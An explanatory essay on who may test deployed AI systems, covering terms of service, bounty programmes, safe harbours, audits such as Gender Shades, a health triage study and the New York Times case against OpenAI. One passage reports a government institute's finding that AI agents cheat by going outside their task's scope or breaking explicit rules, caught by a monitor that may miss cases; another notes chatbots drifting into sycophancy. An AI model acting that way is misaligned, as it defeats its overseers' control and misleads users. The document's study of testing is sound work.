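# Who may test deployed AI systems: the conflicting incentives of operators, security researchers and users

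## Who tests deployed AI systems, and whose permission do they need?

Outside testing is when people who do not work for the company running a released AI system test it, with or without the company's consent. These testers include academics, security specialists, journalists and customers who notice something odd. Permission matters because most widely used AI systems run on a company's own computers, and outsiders reach them over the internet through accounts the company can close. The company therefore usually decides who may test its system, and the people whom an undiscovered fault would harm seldom have a say. The company has reasons both to welcome testing and to fear it.

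### Operators, researchers and users

The operator is the company that runs a deployed AI system and controls access to it, whether or not it built the underlying model. Often another company built the model, since developers sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and other firms build products on top. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common flaw-reporting system, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people use on Anthropic's website, through its API, or inside other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets its customers build and share their own versions of the chatbot. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, the customer who builds a version is responsible to OpenAI for that version's output. A tester may therefore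 have to deal with two companies, and be unable to tell from outside which of them caused a fault.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call a company's in-house testing first-party, contracted testing second-party, and testing by people with no contract third-party, with grey areas between these categories. Users mostly don't test the systems they rely on. They have an interest in someone else doing so, but a tester who publishes a working attack before the operator has fixed the fault can hurt them too.

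In an invented case, a health company offers the public a chatbot that runs on a model rented from an AI developer. A pharmacist who studies medication errors suspects that the chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice. It answers correctly when asked a single question about how much paracetamol a feverish two-year-old may have. But when a worried parent writes back several times that the last dose did nothing, the dose it recommends rises towards an amount that could damage the child's liver.

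In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) describe trying to test consumer health chatbots under ordinary conditions of use. They report that stable answers to factual questions masked sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's stated view, which emerged over longer conversations. They give no counts, and much of the paper explains why counts were so hard to get.

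If the pharmacist is right, she has found a flaw, meaning any behaviour or condition that breaches a safety, security or other policy. It isn't a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use to breach the security of a system or its data, because her case involves no attacker, only a parent with an honest question. The distinction determines where her report goes, because many of the channels for receiving such reports were developed for security problems. OpenAI's policy for entering vulnerabilities in CVE, the public catalogue of known security holes, excludes false statements by a model. It also excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. OpenAI asks people to report those through other channels. Hunting for jailbreaks is a form of red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a misuser would,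 whereas the pharmacist can test it by asking what a parent would ask.

### Hosted and downloadable models

People who tested older software usually had their own copy. In 2000, someone testing a word processor could install it, disconnect the machine from the network and try whatever she liked, and the copy would behave the same way a year later. The vendor might sue her over what she published, but it could not watch her work or take the program back.

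A hosted model runs on the operator's servers, so the researcher needs an account, which the operator can refuse or close. She also sees only the answers to her own questions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, contrast this with search engines, which people can use without an account, and with social media, where many posts are public. The pharmacist cannot read what the chatbot told other parents, and neither can the doctors if one of those parents' children arrives in hospital.

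The model may also change while the pharmacist is studying it. Gorijavolu and colleagues found that consumer chatbots changed without version identifiers that a researcher could trace, which made reliable replication impossible. If she records a dangerous answer on Monday, an unannounced update may remove it by Friday. The company can then truthfully say that it cannot reproduce the problem, although a later update may bring it back.

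The operator can log every query. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to use what people type and what the model answers to enforce its rules. An operator can therefore have a record of a test before the tester has decided whether to report anything.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. This restores most of the older arrangement, because the copy stays fixed and the developer sees none of the queries. Longpre et al. wrote in 2024 that most independent red teaming concentrated on OpenAI's models, which were very widely used, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could test locally without risking an account. They based this on their own experience and informal talks with colleagues. Even a downloaded model comes with a licence. Llama 2's licence ended the right of access for anyone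 who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

A bigger limitation is that a model is only one part of a product. Suppose the health company had built its chatbot on downloadable weights. The pharmacist could run that model at home ten thousand times, but without the company's instructions, filters and memory of earlier chats, she would be testing something no parent uses. Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that API access has the same problem, because it may bypass the features that shape answers in the consumer product. Any flaw she found at home would still be worth checking for in the company's chatbot since, as Longpre and Appel note, a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones.

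### Four routes to a test

An evaluator can take part in a test without controlling it. When Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international testing exercise in 2025, its researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that an evaluator with access is independent only if it also controls its priorities, methods and publication, and can keep testing over time. The routes to testing a deployed system differ on much the same points.

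| Route | Who grants access | Who sets the questions | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The operator, to anyone who accepts its terms | The researcher, within those terms | The researcher |
| Bounty or disclosure programme | The operator, under published rules | The researcher, within limits the operator draws | The researcher, usually after a delay |
| Invitation or contract | The operator, to testers it picks | Both, by negotiation | Often the operator, through a right to review or redact |
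| Legal authority | The law | A regulator | The regulator, within the law |

The pharmacist's easiest option is to sign up like any other user. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a February 2025 test of five public chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. Researchers asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five fields, including cancer, vaccines and nutrition, and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice.

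Users who sign up for an account accept terms of service, a contract that usually incorporates a usage policy listing forbidden uses. OpenAI's terms require accurate registration details and bar users from extracting output automatically, getting around rate limits or bypassing safety measures. OpenAI may suspend users if it finds that they have broken the terms, or if their use could harm the company or others. Suspended users can appeal to its support team.

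If the health company has similar terms, the pharmacist can safely type perhaps fifty conversations by hand. If the dangerous answer turns up in one in five hundred conversations, she would have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.998 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.90). She would almost certainly find it in five thousand conversations, but she would need a script to run them, which would breach the terms.

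Someone who tests a deployed AI system does not need anyone's approval to publish the findings. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API and asks researchers to report any safety or security issue to the company immediately. But a company that dislikes a published article can close the tester's account, and the tester then cannot check whether the company has fixed the fault.

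Besides the contract, two American statutes can restrict testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" when researchers abandon a test or withhold its results for fear of lawsuits or account penalties.

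Many operators publish rules for testing their systems and reporting flaws. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets such rules without promising payment. In its policy, for example, OpenAI explains how to request authorisation and which kinds of testing it allows. A bug bounty pays for reports of flaws. Both kinds of programme have a scope, which is the set of systems and kinds of flaw they cover.

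The operator strongly influences which questions researchers ask by setting the scope of testing. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Dosing advice that could injure a child seems to meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because it is not obvious what the discrete remedy would be for a model that gives such advice when parents persist.

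Programmes of this kind generally expect coordinated disclosure, in which the tester reports a problem privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period, often 90 days. The pharmacist might wait three months to publish while parents keep asking the chatbot about doses.

In return she may get some protection. A legal safe harbour is an operator's promise, or a legal rule, that protects testers from legal action if they follow set rules. A technical safe harbour is an operator's promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends both. Both normally cover only good faith testing, which is testing done to improve safety or security, with care to avoid harm. People disagree about who should decide whether testing was done in good faith. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic kept that decision entirely to themselves.

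In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean nearly the opposite, a rule that limits lawsuits against developers who have, for example, followed an approved safety standard. Anyone who sees the phrase in a bill should check whom it protects.

An operator can also choose its testers, and it often shows them things that no account holder sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside evaluators early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Much invited work is done on models before release, and that part does not meet the definition of outside testing.

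Invited testers usually work under an agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the agreement settle access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Operators have the most control over publication. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. For a short evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this removal, as it had kept the right to do.

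If the health company invited the pharmacist in, she could read the instructions it gives the model and run her five thousand conversations against a version that didn't change during the tests. She might well learn whether the instructions or the model caused the fault, but then need the company's approval to tell anyone. The company could also choose not to invite her if it feared what she would find.

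A public body with the legal power to demand evidence does not need the operator's consent. Medical regulators have this power over devices. Gorijavolu and colleagues explain that the US Food and Drug Administration can require post-market surveillance of certain devices, which is the systematic collection of safety data after they go on sale, and that European rules are similar. They call the analogy with language models imperfect but instructive, and they want comparable requirements for models that guide patients.

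A general chatbot does not fit easily into that framework. American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, and OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A regulator can set aside such a statement and consider how the company markets its product, so a chatbot sold specifically for health advice would be more likely than ChatGPT to count as a device. Even then, the pharmacist could send the regulator her fifty conversations, but the regulator would decide whether to act on them. Under the FDA's surveillance rules, it would order the manufacturer, rather than the pharmacist, to collect the data.

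## What do users gain from testing by outsiders?

Outside testing helps users if it finds faults that the operator has missed or ignored, and if someone then fixes them. It is harder to prove that a test led to a fix than that it found a fault, because a company that improves its product after an embarrassing test may have already planned the improvement. One of the best-known attempts to find out whether testing leads to fixes predates today's chatbots and concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman.

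### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three such products in the spring of 2017, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Buolamwini and Gebru used the companies' APIs, as any developer could. Existing collections of test photographs contained few women with dark skin, so they assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

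Each product classified between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, a figure its vendor could have truthfully advertised. But among darker-skinned women, the products were wrong between a fifth and a third of the time, when random guessing would have been wrong half the time. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8%. Poor photographs did not fully explain the difference. *Gender Shades* reports that on the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent, every one of Microsoft's mistakes involved a darker-skinned woman.

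The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them two months later. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three products on the same photographs. They also tested two products that the first audit had left out, one from Amazon and one from a small firm called Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

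| Company | Named in first audit | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 8.7 |
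| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 6.6 |

The comparison has no earlier error rates for Amazon and Kairos, the two companies that serve as its control group. Amazon's error rate for darker women might have stood at 31% all along, or it might have been falling. To have improved by as many percentage points as IBM, Amazon would have had to start at about 49%, which seems unlikely for a product on sale, and Kairos at about 40%, which is easier to believe. The auditors also didn't choose the two companies at random. They chose Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, but its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker women.

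The better evidence about cause comes from what the named companies did and said. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about 190. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. IBM's chief scientist said that he had acted on an email from the auditors, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). Companies like to appear responsive, which makes such statements somewhat less reliable. Together with the dates, they make it likely that the audit at least sped up IBM's and Microsoft's updates. They don't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, and for Megvii there is little evidence beyond the timing.

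The improvement may also be narrower than it appears in the table. Although the auditors kept their photographs private between the two tests, their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the collection and tune its product to it. Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from matching a face to a name. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that, on one common kind of matching, they produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

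### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the second audit within a day. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud-computing unit, called the findings misleading. He objected that the auditors had tested face analysis but drawn conclusions about face recognition, used a version Amazon had since replaced, and not disclosed their confidence threshold. Amazon's Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to ignore matches scoring below 99%. Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

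Amazon was right on the first point, about what the audit had measured. Buolamwini answered, in WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, that a company whose system is biased on human faces probably has the same problem in its other face products. That is a good reason to test the other products, but it doesn't show what the tests would find.

The complaint about versions is weaker. Amazon released its improvements in November 2018, three months after the test, so the audit described the product customers were using at the time. Buolamwini also asked how many customers had moved to the new version, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

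Amazon's objection about the confidence threshold matters more, and ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, made the same criticism in its *Note to Press* (2019). The threshold can have a large effect on the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own replica of the audit, compared with the auditors' 17%, at least partly because it counted only answers with a confidence above 99%.

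But a confidence threshold replaces some wrong answers with no answer, which also burdens the people affected. In the first audit, IBM's product gave its lowest confidence scores to darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would therefore discard more of their results than any other group's, and the published error rate would not show this.

A threshold also protects people only if customers use it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, one of Amazon's police customers, told a reporter that it neither set nor used one, though it later added that officers treated the software's matches only as leads. Amazon's own test did not settle the argument, because Amazon published too little about its images for outsiders to check the result. Amazon could not reproduce the auditors' numbers, and Wood complained that the auditors had ignored its offers to collaborate. Twenty-six researchers, including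 a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud unit, later publicly sided with the auditors, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

### A teddy bear and a triage tool

The link between a test and a company's response is easier to trace in the case of Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore toymaker FoloToy built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published the results of conversations of up to an hour with several AI toys. Kumma had explained where to find matches and how to light them, and had discussed sex in detail after the researchers raised the subject.

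OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its products and told PIRG it did so because of "the concerns raised in your report", according to Notebookcheck. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) also records the incident in a public register.

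The company gave its reason in writing, so no control group is needed to establish why it acted. It is less clear how much safer the toy became. Santa Clara University notes that the bear was back on sale a week later, after what the company called a rigorous review. AFP found that the bear had moved to a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG had tested a bear running on GPT-4o, so a parent deciding whether to buy the new one would need somebody to test it again.

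OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. NDTV reports that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York published a test of it in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and gave the chatbot 16 variations of each, which produced 960 answers. Three physicians had independently judged how urgently each patient needed care.

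ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency. But it told about 65% of patients with minor complaints to seek care they didn't need, and it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Overestimating urgency mostly leads to a needless appointment, while underestimating it could kill someone. Pulse describes cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in which the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed to go to an emergency department.

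OpenAI said it welcomed independent research but called this study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" (quoted in Healthcare Brew, 2026). The company told Medical Economics that people normally have a conversation with the chatbot, answering its follow-up questions and adding details, whereas the researchers had asked for a verdict after one message.

OpenAI's objection to the headline number is reasonable. The researchers tested variations on only 60 patients, and only some of those were emergencies. Real emergencies won't occur in the same proportions or be described in the same words, so the number doesn't show that ChatGPT Health tells half of all users with an emergency to wait.

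The reply is a weak defence of the product, though. Follow-up questions help when a patient has left something out, but clinicians wrote these descriptions. In one case, according to Digital Health Insights, the patient had signs of early respiratory failure, and the chatbot described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. Another question would not have supplied a missing fact, because the chatbot had already identified the danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that a tool that fails on clean clinical information is unlikely to do better on patients' incomplete accounts.

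OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a separate *Nature Medicine* study, which used members of the public to simulate how people consult chatbots, and reports that many laypeople don't know how to use them well. Gorijavolu and colleagues found that longer conversations can also make the answers worse, with chatbots shifting towards the user's view. Calling a test unrealistic defends the product only if realistic use would go better, and OpenAI is best placed to find out because it can study how people actually use the product.

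OpenAI said that it was still working on the tool's safety and reliability before offering it to more people, but this was a general promise that mentioned no specific change resulting from the study. The study did give users a warning that someone with diabetes could act on without waiting for the company.

### Comparing one vendor with another

All three of these tests looked for faults in particular products. A buyer choosing between products needs to compare them, and the companies' own reports are a poor basis for comparison because each company can choose its own tests. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published a comparison of how often AI models cheat when they work as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The institute counted a model as cheating when it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited.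 It had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

An automated monitor read the record of each run, and the institute warned that its figures could be too low because the monitor could miss cases. A buyer can still use such a comparison to avoid a model that cheats far more often than its rivals. The exact rates are less useful because they describe the institute's tasks, and a company that wants an agent to process invoices can't assume that the agent would cheat at the same rate. A large gap between two models is more likely to carry over to other work than a small one.

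Private companies also test AI systems, and some of them sell security products. Gray Swan, an AI security company, uses attacks discovered by a network of more than 23,000 people. Its products include Shade, which attacks a customer's AI systems to find their weaknesses, and Cygnal, which blocks unsafe behaviour while a system is running. Alarming test results help sell both. Gray Swan also names Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its platform, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. A buyer about to spend a lot of money based on Gray Swan's results should want a second measurement from someone without such ties, although the ties don't make the results wrong.

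### Why an operator's own tests are not enough

OpenAI, Google and Amazon test their own products and know more about them than any outsider does. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, security, law and other fields, argues that outsiders should test these products too. Its argument is based on who the testers are, whom they answer to, and how often different companies' systems share a flaw.

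An operator's staff cannot know everything its users know. In a talk about the paper, Longpre (2025) estimated that about a billion people were using these systems, in tens of languages, and doubted that any company's testers spoke all those languages fluently. Outsiders also include doctors and lawyers who can recognise a bad answer in their own field, as can the pharmacist with the dosing question. Because she knows what too much paracetamol does to a child, she can help find faults even if the operator's engineers are better at testing.

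Outside testers can publish faults that a company's employees may find but be unable to get fixed or made public. But independence from the operator doesn't make a tester neutral. Consumer groups need attention, academics need striking results, and Buolamwini combined her research with campaigning, as Insurance Journal points out. The practical safeguard is for testers to publish enough of their method that someone who disagrees with them can repeat the work. Amazon failed to do this with its 12,000 images.

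The face-analysis audits give good support to the argument about shared flaws, because all five companies' products did worst on the same group of women. Longpre and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models. A company has little reason to test its rivals' products or to warn them if it finds a flaw, whereas an outsider can try the same question on all of them in an afternoon. At present, though, the benefit often ends with the discovery. Longpre says people who find a flaw tend to tell nobody, email a single company or post it on social media.

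The paper doesn't count the serious flaws that outsiders found and in-house teams had missed. That would be hard to do, because companies seldom publish what their own testers knew. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for years without ever testing the teddy bear Kumma, since another company had put the model into the toy. Where the operator built the whole product, as with ChatGPT Health, an outsider can't tell whether the company had already seen the problem.

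### What testing costs users

Testing can harm the people it is meant to protect, for example by invading their privacy. Someone who checks whether a chatbot reveals other customers' conversations may end up reading one. Fixing the flaws that testing finds can also intrude on people. After the first face audit, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

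Tests can also disrupt the service. If the health company's chatbot passed worrying cases to a nurse, the pharmacist's five thousand automated conversations about a feverish toddler could fill the nurse's queue with children who don't exist while real parents waited, even though they would hardly slow a large chatbot down. Similarly, a careless test of an agent that can send messages or spend money reaches people who never agreed to take part. When an operator reacts to a test by cutting off a developer, that developer's product may stop working for customers who have already paid for it.

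Testers can avoid many of these drawbacks by choosing methods that don't require real users' conversations. The face auditors used official portraits of politicians, Ramaswamy and colleagues invented their patients, and PIRG's researchers themselves talked to the toys.

The risk from publication is harder to avoid and depends on the flaw. Anyone can read that ChatGPT Health underestimates emergencies without learning how to attack it, but publishing a working jailbreak to warn users also shows attackers how to use it. Longpre and Appel note that publishing before a fix is riskier when systems share the flaw. If a tester reports a shared flaw to only one company and publishes once that company has fixed its product, the other companies' customers are exposed to an attack that their operators may not know about.

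## Why would an operator discourage testing that helps its users?

An operator pays most of the costs of an outside test, but its users get most of the benefit. The operator can therefore expect to lose money on a test that is well worth doing, even when the tester is careful and the operator is honest.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the invented health company is deciding whether to let an outsider test its dosing chatbot. The figures are invented too. The test has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cost users $5 million. The company would bear $0.5 million of that loss, since most families would never connect a child's illness with the chatbot, and few of those who did would sue. Handling the tester's report would cost $50,000 in staff time. The company also expects the test to cost it $200,000 in bad publicity and litigation, averaged over tests that find a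 flaw and tests that don't.

Finding the flaw would save the company $100,000 on average (20% of $0.5 million), but the test would cost it $250,000, so allowing the test means an expected loss of $150,000. For society as a whole, the test would prevent an expected $1 million of harm and cost $50,000 in handling, a gain of $950,000. That gain excludes the company's $200,000 in publicity and litigation costs because they are mostly transfers. Customers who leave pay a rival instead, and damages go to injured people. Lawyers' fees are a real cost to society, but even if the whole $200,000 were wasted, the gain would still be $750,000.

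An obvious remedy is to make the company pay for more of the harm. The table shows the effect of a new liability law that quadruples both the company's share of the harm and its cost of publicity and litigation. In the last column, the company fixes the flaw promptly, and courts and customers treat the company leniently, so publicity and litigation still cost it $200,000.

| Expected effect of allowing the test | Original liability | Liability × 4 | Liability × 4, with a prompt fix |
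|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share of harm avoided | +$100,000 | +$400,000 | +$400,000 |
| Handling the report | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Publicity and litigation | −$200,000 | −$800,000 | −$200,000 |
| **Company's gain or loss** | **−$150,000** | **−$450,000** | **+$150,000** |

Quadrupling liability gives the company a stronger reason to refuse the test. The report already cost the company twice what the fix saved, and quadrupling both amounts quadruples the net loss. The company gains from the test only if fixing the flaw limits what the report costs.

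This result depends heavily on the $200,000 average. If publicity and litigation follow only when the test finds a flaw, they must cost $1 million for each flaw found, twice what the company would pay if nobody looked. That is plausible for a flaw that has already injured people, who might learn from the test that they have a claim, but much less plausible for one that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

Secrecy is also worth less to a company that expects the flaw to come out anyway. If there were a 75% chance of the same publicity and lawsuits without the test, the company would break even by allowing it. Higher liability can then encourage testing, as its supporters hope. With these figures, quadrupling liability makes the test more attractive to the company if the chance of exposure without it is above 50%, and less attractive if the chance is lower. That chance is probably above 50% for a chatbot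 with hundreds of millions of users and below 50% for one sold to twenty clinics.

Society gains only if somebody acts on the result. If the company ignores the report and nobody else hears of it, the $50,000 spent on the test is wasted. The leniency in the last column may also mean less compensation for people whom the flaw has already hurt.

Companies seldom admit that they blocked a test to avoid a lawsuit, so the evidence about their motives is mostly indirect. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues feared that AI companies would follow social media platforms in restricting researchers' access, which could prevent damaging headlines and lawsuits but harm the public. The costs in the table are easier to establish than the companies' motives.

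### What a report does in a lawsuit

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which usually depends on what the company knew or should have known. Suppose the pharmacist emails the health company in March, the company does nothing, and a child goes to hospital in June after a parent follows the chatbot's advice. The parents' lawyer will ask for every complaint the company received about dosing, and the email will prove that the company was warned three months earlier. Without it, the lawyer would have to argue that the company should have found the flaw by itself.

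Product liability works similarly when a manufacturer is accused of failing to warn its customers, since American courts generally ask whether it knew or could have known of the risk. Proof that a company knowingly ignored a danger can also support punitive damages, which courts add to punish the defendant. A company that refuses to look for flaws is still responsible for what it should have known, but proving that is harder than proving actual knowledge with a dated email.

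An outsider's report, such as a pharmacist's email, is also harder to keep out of court than some internal documents, because attorney-client privilege doesn't cover it. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI wanted its messages with lawyers about deleting pirated data. Those messages could expose OpenAI to billions in damages if they showed that it knowingly broke copyright law, but the judge said at a hearing that the privilege might protect them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

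In the US, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence does give companies some encouragement to fix things, because it stops claimants from using a later repair as proof of negligence or of a defect. If the health company corrects its chatbot after a child falls ill, the parents can't use the correction as an admission of fault. But many courts do not extend this protection to the test report that led to the repair, so the rule meets only part of the requirement in the last column of the table.

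Strict liability might come closer, because it would increase the company's share of the harm without making the report so much more dangerous. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, defines it as responsibility for causing harm regardless of negligence or intention. The parents would not need the email to prove that the company was careless, although it might still help them prove that the chatbot caused the injury. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could limit open-source AI development. If a liability shield instead removed both the company's share of the harm and the cost of the report, the company would still lose $50,000 on handling and would have no financial reason to fix anything.

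A test can also create a duty to report a data breach. If a tester gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's messages, someone without permission has seen personal data. European law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, says it is unclear what counts as a reportable breach. It notes that many privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, and that regulators may be more likely to treat a test as a breach if the company had not authorised it.

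HackerOne has a commercial interest in persuading companies to authorise testing, but its reasoning seems sound. Permission can reduce this legal risk, whereas a ban leaves it in place when someone tests anyway. Even with permission, the company would still have to check its logs in case someone else had used the same vulnerability earlier.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

In copyright cases, a chatbot's answer can be evidence against the operator. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached an exhibit of ChatGPT answers that copied its articles. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Times and the other news publishers in the case now claim infringement of more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land, so even the minimum damages would be about $8 billion.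 OpenAI disputes that damages should be calculated per article, and argues there is no evidence it copied some 4.5 million of the works.

In February 2024 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, saying that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. OpenAI complained that the tester had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It told the court that it could get ChatGPT to produce memorised articles by entering their opening words or sentences, according to Bloomberg Law's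 *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

If the Times's description is right, "hacking" is a misleading word for what it did. OpenAI has a better argument about frequency. Deliberately getting ChatGPT to copy an article proves that it can, but doesn't show how often ordinary users receive copies. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million real conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 verbatim copies. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies.

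Both sides also tested the models deliberately. OpenAI's expert sent ordinary prompts about 710 articles and found no copying in the more than 68,000 answers. He then sent more than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles and extracted an average of 2.3% of their content. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models the public cannot use. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works.

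These figures come from a brief in which OpenAI argues its own case. They suggest that copying is rare in ordinary use, which matters for how much the publishers have lost. They also confirm that the models can reproduce some of the text, as the Times's exhibit was meant to show.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to block answers that copied articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A low rate of copying measured with the filter running would not show how often ChatGPT copied articles before the filter was introduced.

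The same month, OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the Times's exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports. In September both sides asked for summary judgment, a decision without a full trial. The publishers were still waiting for that decision in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The motions mainly concern copying and fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission, so the decision may not settle whether the testing was improper. OpenAI still calls the testing "a clear misuse of our products" in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

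Unlike most testers, the Times was gathering evidence for a lawsuit. But a researcher who wanted to know whether a model had memorised people's medical records would use much the same method, and she could reasonably worry that the operator would accuse her of misusing the system if she succeeded.

### Sales, reputation and Evolv's weapons scanners

A company can lose customers over a bad test result even if nobody sues. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners for schools, hospitals and stadiums. It advertised that its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In 2021 its chief executive said the system had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to the BBC.

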